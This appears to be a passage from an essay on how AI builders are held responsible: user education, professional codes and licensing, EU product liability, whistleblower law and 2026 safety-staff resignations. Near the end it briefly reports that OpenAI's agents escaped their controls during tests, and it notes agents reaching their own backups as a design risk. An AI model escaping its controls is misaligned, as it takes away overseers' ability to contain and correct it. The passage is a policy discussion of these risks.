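Tesla also faces claims from buyers who say it deceived them about its cars' ability to drive themselves. Law360's *Tesla Asks 9th Circ. To Decertify 'Full Self-Driving' Ad Class* reports Tesla's argument that the buyers cannot sue as a group because nothing proves they all saw the disputed statement on its website. Tesla may be right about the law, but if it doubts that all its customers read a sales page, it has little reason to assume that they all read the safety instructions.

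### Does teaching users shift the blame to them?

Educating users about a danger lets a builder blame them when it causes harm. This objection is serious because education costs much less than a safer design and leaves a record that is useful in court. Education also favours people with the time and schooling to learn. A user who has clicked through ten pages of warnings may be no safer, but will find it harder to complain. Elish's moral crumple zone can include customers as well as employees.

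Builders should still teach users, because people cannot oversee or contest what they do not understand. A driver who does not know that a system fails to detect parked cars has no reason to watch for them. The Austrian woman who was refused a phone contract needed to know how the assessment worked before she could show that it made no sense. Keeping people ignorant would not protect them from blame either, since the jury assigned McGee two-thirds of the responsibility even though he had trusted his car.

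The objection rules out education as a substitute for safe design, but it gives no reason to withhold information. Information helps only if the person who receives it can act on it. A parent who learns that a child has threatened self-harm can go to the child's room, and a patient who learns that an answer is doubtful can call a doctor. A notice under every answer that "AI can make mistakes" gives the user a share of the responsibility but almost no way to exercise it. Boden and colleagues acknowledged that an owner may have to supervise a robot's user, for instance when a parent buys one for a child, but a parent can do this only if the builder explains what to watch for and supplies a way to stop the robot.

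Builders can find out whether their teaching works by testing what users believe and do afterwards. A carmaker could ask new owners what its system will do in five or six common situations, ask again a month later, and compare the answers with what the system really does. Counting how many people opened the manual or ticked a box would not be enough. If a third of owners still think the car will stop for a parked vehicle when it may not, the manufacturer has to change the system's name, the display or the car, because those owners will be driving with that belief whatever is in the manual.

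## What holds AI builders to these duties?

A carmaker can learn from such a test that a third of its customers are mistaken and still change nothing, unless somebody makes it act. Some professionals have a personal reason to act. In the United States, for example, a state can take away the licence an engineer needs to approve the plans for a bridge, and getting that licence usually takes a degree, two exams and about four years of supervised work.

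Missouri did this after two walkways collapsed at the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City in 1981, killing 114 people. In the original design, long rods hung from the ceiling and passed through both walkways, so the joints on the upper walkway carried only that walkway's load. The steel company proposed shorter rods that hung the lower walkway from the upper one. This doubled the load on the upper joints, and the engineers approved the drawings without checking them properly. The engineers later blamed the steel company, but the two in charge lost their licences, and a state appeals court held that they could not pass their responsibility to someone else.

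Nobody needs a licence to build an AI system, even one that will run a sewage plant or decide who gets a loan. An AI engineer who loses a job over careless work can start another the next day. Many other engineers don't need a licence either, because most US states exempt people who design products for a manufacturer. Carmakers, for example, face regulators and lawsuits, but their designers are usually unlicensed.

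### What the codes require

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), an international society of computing professionals, has a code of ethics that covers two of Bryson's three duties fairly well. ACM (2018) tells leaders to "take special care of systems that become integrated into the infrastructure of society". Where no adequate standards of care exist, professionals have a duty to see that somebody develops them. Under a stricter clause on machine learning, if nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, its builders must reassess them frequently, "or it should not be deployed". None of these clauses mentions a safe state, but a builder could hardly follow them without planning for failure.

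Clause 2.7 sets out the duty to educate. Professionals should "foster public awareness and understanding of computing", including its limitations, and respectfully correct misleading information. This duty goes further than the notices that most AI laws require, because it concerns what people understand.

The ACM code does not explicitly require builders to preserve the systems they retire. Its clause on retiring systems protects people who still depend on them, saying that leaders should investigate alternatives to ending support, warn users long beforehand and help them with a "graceful migration" to something else. By that standard, two weeks was short notice for the users of GPT-4o. But a company could do all this and then delete the only copy of a system. The code comes closest to forbidding that in its definition of harm, which includes the "unjustified destruction" of information.

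Members of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) promise in its 2020 code to put public safety first, to disclose dangers promptly and to improve public understanding of technology, "including intelligent systems". The National Society of Professional Engineers, which represents licensed engineers in the United States, also puts public safety first. Its members must tell their employer, and any other appropriate authority, if somebody overrules their judgement in a way that endangers life or property. Its code encourages them to extend public knowledge of engineering but doesn't require it. Neither code mentions preserving systems, so that duty still lacks the support of a professional body.

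These codes also carry different penalties. State licensing boards enforce rules much like the professional engineers' code, and can end an engineer's career. ACM can at most expel a member, who can go on building AI. Expulsion is a stronger penalty than Bryson's proposed league of agent builders could have imposed, but it does little to deter people who never joined ACM.

### Do codes change decisions?

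Only one experiment seems to have tested whether the ACM code changes what software developers decide. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) asked 63 students and 105 professionals to imagine they had just become lead developer at a fictional company. About half learned that the company's culture was based on strong ethical standards. The others learned that it was based on the ACM code, and saw a short version of the code. Everyone then read 11 scenarios and, for each one, chose between two actions or said they were unsure. Most of the scenarios were based on real dilemmas from an online forum for programmers or on an earlier study.

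The code made no statistically significant difference in any scenario, for students or professionals, but the study was too small to rule out a useful effect. In the scenario about reporting a problem, 71% of the professionals who saw the code chose the first action, compared with 59% of those who did not. With groups of about 50, that result is consistent with an effect anywhere from a fall of 6 percentage points to a rise of 30. Participants also saw the code in a single sitting and only said what they would do. A code that a company enforces and trains people on for years might work differently. McNamara and colleagues note that several studies of other occupations found fewer unethical choices when people had a code, while others found no effect. There appears to be no published replication with software developers.

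*On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* (2022) cites four other works to support the view that guidelines alone do not change professionals' decisions. Part of the reason may be that few developers know the guidelines. Only 51 of the 105 professionals in the experiment had heard of the ACM beforehand, and 39 knew it had a code.

One of the scenarios resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which software made diesel cars run cleanly only when it detected an emissions test. Forty-two of the 105 professionals said they would write such software. Nineteen students recognised the real case, and none of them said they would write it. These students may have differed from the others in other ways, but the result suggests that teaching developers about real disasters could do more than giving them a list of principles. The Therac-25 would be a good case to start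 with.

Even a developer who remembers the code may have little power to follow it. In a survey reported in *Who Speaks for Ethics?* (2025), 14 of the 22 developers who put release deadlines first said that this interfered with ethical considerations, as did 14 of the 25 who put investors' expectations first. These groups are small, but the problem is familiar. A code for individuals also can't do much about decisions that belong to the company, which *Ethics in the Software Development Process* (2020) says include whether to build a product at all.

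### Should AI builders need a licence?

Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, argues in *AI's Hippocratic Oath* that AI engineering should become a full profession. She thinks harmful systems come from engineers who do not know how to build better ones or whose employers tell them not to. She would require a licence to build commercial AI products, have engineers develop technical standards for each field, and make them responsible for policing one another.

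A licence would help most when a manager tells an engineer to skip a safety test. Without licensing, the manager can replace anyone who refuses. If everyone qualified to do the work would risk their career by skipping the test, any replacement would have the same reason to refuse. No voluntary code protects engineers in this way.

One objection to licensing is that an exam needs right answers, and the knowledge it would test is unsettled. ACM opposed licensing software engineers around 2000 because it thought the idea was premature and unlikely to improve software. Knowledge is even less settled in AI, where ISO/IEC's technical report on functional safety put some technology in a class for which nobody had adequate methods. The public might therefore wrongly take a licence as proof that its holder can make an AI system safe.

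But some of the relevant knowledge is old, and an exam could test it. It could ask why two redundant channels fail together, how to set a threshold for refusing to answer, or why an agent should not be able to reach its own backups. Someone who could not answer these questions should probably not be designing a controller for a sewage plant. American engineering boards introduced a licensing exam in software engineering in 2013 but dropped it in 2019, after the first five sittings had attracted only 81 candidates. Hardly any programmers needed the licence, so the low turnout suggests that an optional licence will attract few people, but it is little evidence about whether such an exam can test the right things.

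A more serious drawback is that licensing creates barriers to entry. A 2015 White House report on licensed occupations found that stricter licensing had improved quality in only two of the 12 studies it reviewed, and that licensing often raised prices. People who would not have had a licence have also contributed a lot to AI. Alex Krizhevsky, for example, was still a student when he trained AlexNet. Sharma's proposal would not have stopped him, because it covers only commercial products, but it might have stopped a small start-up from selling what he made. A sensible compromise would be to require a licence only for work on systems whose failure could seriously hurt people, as states do with bridges.

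The last objection is that too many people contribute to an AI system for any one of them to answer for it. One team collects the data, another trains the model, a third writes the system prompt, and a customer connects the result to a database. Construction has the same problem and solves it by having one engineer sign for the whole structure, which is why the engineers in Kansas City could not blame the steel company. The comparison is imperfect, because those engineers could have found the fault with a short calculation, and nobody can check a large model that way. But an engineer could still check and sign that the model cannot override the safety system, that the fallback works and that staff have practised using it.

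The British government is starting with the people who check AI systems rather than those who build them. Its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, published in September 2025, sets out plans for a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework for independent AI assessors, which could later lead to professional certification. Financial auditing is somewhat similar, since a company can let anyone keep its books but needs a qualified auditor to approve its accounts. The plan avoids creating barriers for builders. But assessors have power only if someone requires an assessment, and a voluntary scheme leaves that decision to the builder or its customers.

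### Liability for defective AI

Product liability makes the company pay for harm caused by a defective product, whoever made the mistake. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive applies to products marketed from 9 December 2026 and expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

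The directive also gives a partial answer to Matthias's responsibility gap. According to its preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for harm the behaviour causes. The maker of his learning lift would have to pay if the lift injured someone, even if no employee was to blame. Manufacturers have a defence if the state of scientific knowledge made the defect impossible to discover, though member states can restrict this defence. Courts will have to decide whether a builder can use it when the builder did not know what its model would do, but knew that models can behave unexpectedly.

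Only some kinds of harm count:

| Harm caused by a defective AI system | Can the victim claim under the directive? |
|---|---|
| Untreated sewage makes a resident ill | Yes |
| A chatbot causes a medically recognised psychological injury | Yes |
| A private user's files disappear | Yes, for financial losses such as the cost of recovery |
| A coding agent deletes a company's database | No, because the data were for professional use |
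| A lender's model wrongly refuses a loan | No, because the loss is purely economic |

In Bryson's two examples, the builder of a sewage controller has a strong financial reason to make it fail safely, while the builder of a credit checker has to worry about credit and data protection law instead.

The directive could also encourage builders to keep old models, because a court must presume a product defective if the manufacturer withholds relevant evidence. But this applies only to evidence the manufacturer still has, not to a model the builder deleted before anyone complained. Preservation would therefore need a separate rule.

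American courts are still deciding whether a chatbot is a product. They have generally refused to treat the ideas in a book as one. In 1991 a federal appeals court rejected a claim by two people who needed liver transplants after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia, though it suggested that software might be different. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, Anne Conway, let Megan Garcia sue Character.AI over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. Conway treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as its lack of age checks, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no higher court ruled on her reasoning.

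Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI on similar claims in August 2025. OpenAI replied that he had misused ChatGPT, breaching terms that barred under-18s from using it without a parent's consent. Critics of user education fear that builders will shift blame to users in this way.

Liability gives builders too little incentive when most victims never sue. Suppose a $10 million safeguard would prevent 20 injuries, each of which would bring $1 million in damages. Society would gain from the safeguard, but if only two victims sue and win, the company saves $8 million by leaving it out. The safeguard would save the company money only if each winner received more than $5 million, which is an argument for punitive damages like those against Tesla. No award can deter a company from risking a disaster that would cost more than the company is worth.

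### Objecting and reporting

Before a disaster, the only people who know about the danger often work for the builder. They can object to their managers, as software engineers at Volkswagen did over software that cheated emissions tests. According to McNamara and colleagues, those engineers did not take their concerns to the authorities. The company sold the cars, and the extra pollution caused an estimated 59 early deaths in the United States alone. Obeying the company did not protect James Liang, an engineer who had worked on the software and later went to prison.

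ACM's code requires professionals who see signs of a harmful risk to report them. If leaders do nothing, it may be necessary to "blow the whistle". The code also warns that careless reports can do harm, and tells professionals to assess the situation first. But ACM cannot protect a member whose employer retaliates, so the duty to report is hard to fulfill unless the law supports it.

Ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts. In June 2024, current and former employees of AI companies wrote in an open letter that many of the risks they worried about were not illegal. California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, closes some of this gap. It bars companies that develop the largest models from punishing certain employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, roughly one that could kill or seriously injure more than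 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage. The biggest companies must also provide an anonymous reporting channel and give the person who made the report monthly updates on what they are doing about the problem.

The law protects only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, and only if they report to certain parties, such as the state attorney general, a federal authority or someone with authority inside the company. Other laws would have to protect an engineer who finds that a loan model discriminates, or a researcher who notices a danger outside their job, even though the researcher may understand the model better than anyone on the safety team. In Europe, people who report breaches of the AI Act have had whistleblower protection since August 2026.

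### Leaving

Jacob Coxon resigned publicly after three years working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He wrote in his September 2026 statement that "neither company is acting responsibly" and that both were racing towards AI that improves itself (reproduced in Revkin, 2026, *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic*). Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, stresses that Coxon thought the companies' safety work inadequate for the pressure on it but did not call it fake. Coxon also thought that private companies should not decide alone whether to develop such systems.

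Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment, or making AI systems pursue the aims people intend, replied that he agreed with Coxon. His personal judgement was that the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade is above 10%. He believed that Anthropic was "trying its best" but said it did not yet have a plan for aligning AI much more capable than people. Nolan (2026) points out in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that people had resigned with such warnings before, but this time important staff who remained at the company publicly agreed.

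David Robinson left OpenAI a few weeks later. He had overseen safety reports for 12 model launches and led the drafting of the company's framework for managing severe risks, according to Japan Today's *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants*. In an essay for *The Atlantic*, he praised his colleagues but wrote that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error", which he considered too dangerous now that its agents had escaped their controls during tests. He wanted AI companies to copy the layers of backup used in aviation and nuclear power, so that one person's mistake could not cause a disaster. "AI companies don't know how – but other people do," he wrote. A year earlier, the National Academies had reached a similar view of machine-learning researchers.

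OpenAI responded that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers, improving its monitoring and making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). That same week it shelved the launch of a new Astra model that had failed the company's safety tests. This is evidence in OpenAI's favour, since a company that ignored its safety staff would have released the model. It doesn't fully answer Robinson, because the incidents he described happened during testing, before any decision about release.

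Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped to create modern AI, called on safety-minded staff to leave the leading companies. In an open letter to researchers, Bengio (2026) wrote, as a warning, that for years he had dismissed colleagues' fears by "believing what I needed to believe" so that he could continue work he loved. If he is right about this, people who stay are poor judges of their own reasons for staying.

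Employees who worry about safety have a reason to stay, because somebody has to run the tests. If they all resign, the next model that should fail may pass. Staff can also see evidence that companies never publish, and they lose most of that access when they leave. The argument that a competitor will build the system anyway is a weaker reason to stay. Coxon described researchers at both companies who saw the hazards and continued for that reason, but if everyone accepts the argument, nobody ever stops. Only a rule that binds every company removes that reason to continue. AI executives had just promised at the White House to regulate themselves, with internal controls and outside analysts, but Japan Today describes this as an alternative to government rules.

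Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team to join METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI companies' systems. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) argues that competition pushes every leading company to spend too little on safety, and that Anthropic had avoided an incident as severe as OpenAI's partly through luck. An outside evaluator's career does not depend on the company, but METR still needs companies to give it access to their systems.

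Resigning can attract attention. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that public interest in AI risk surged after Coxon's post, helped by calls for a slowdown from the heads of the companies. But the effect of a resignation on safety depends on what the person did. Coxon's work made models more capable, so a company that could not replace him would move slightly more slowly. Robinson examined models before their release, so OpenAI's safety reports may get worse if it cannot replace him. Someone in his position has good reason to stay while their objections can delay a launch, and much less reason once the company only wants their name on the report.
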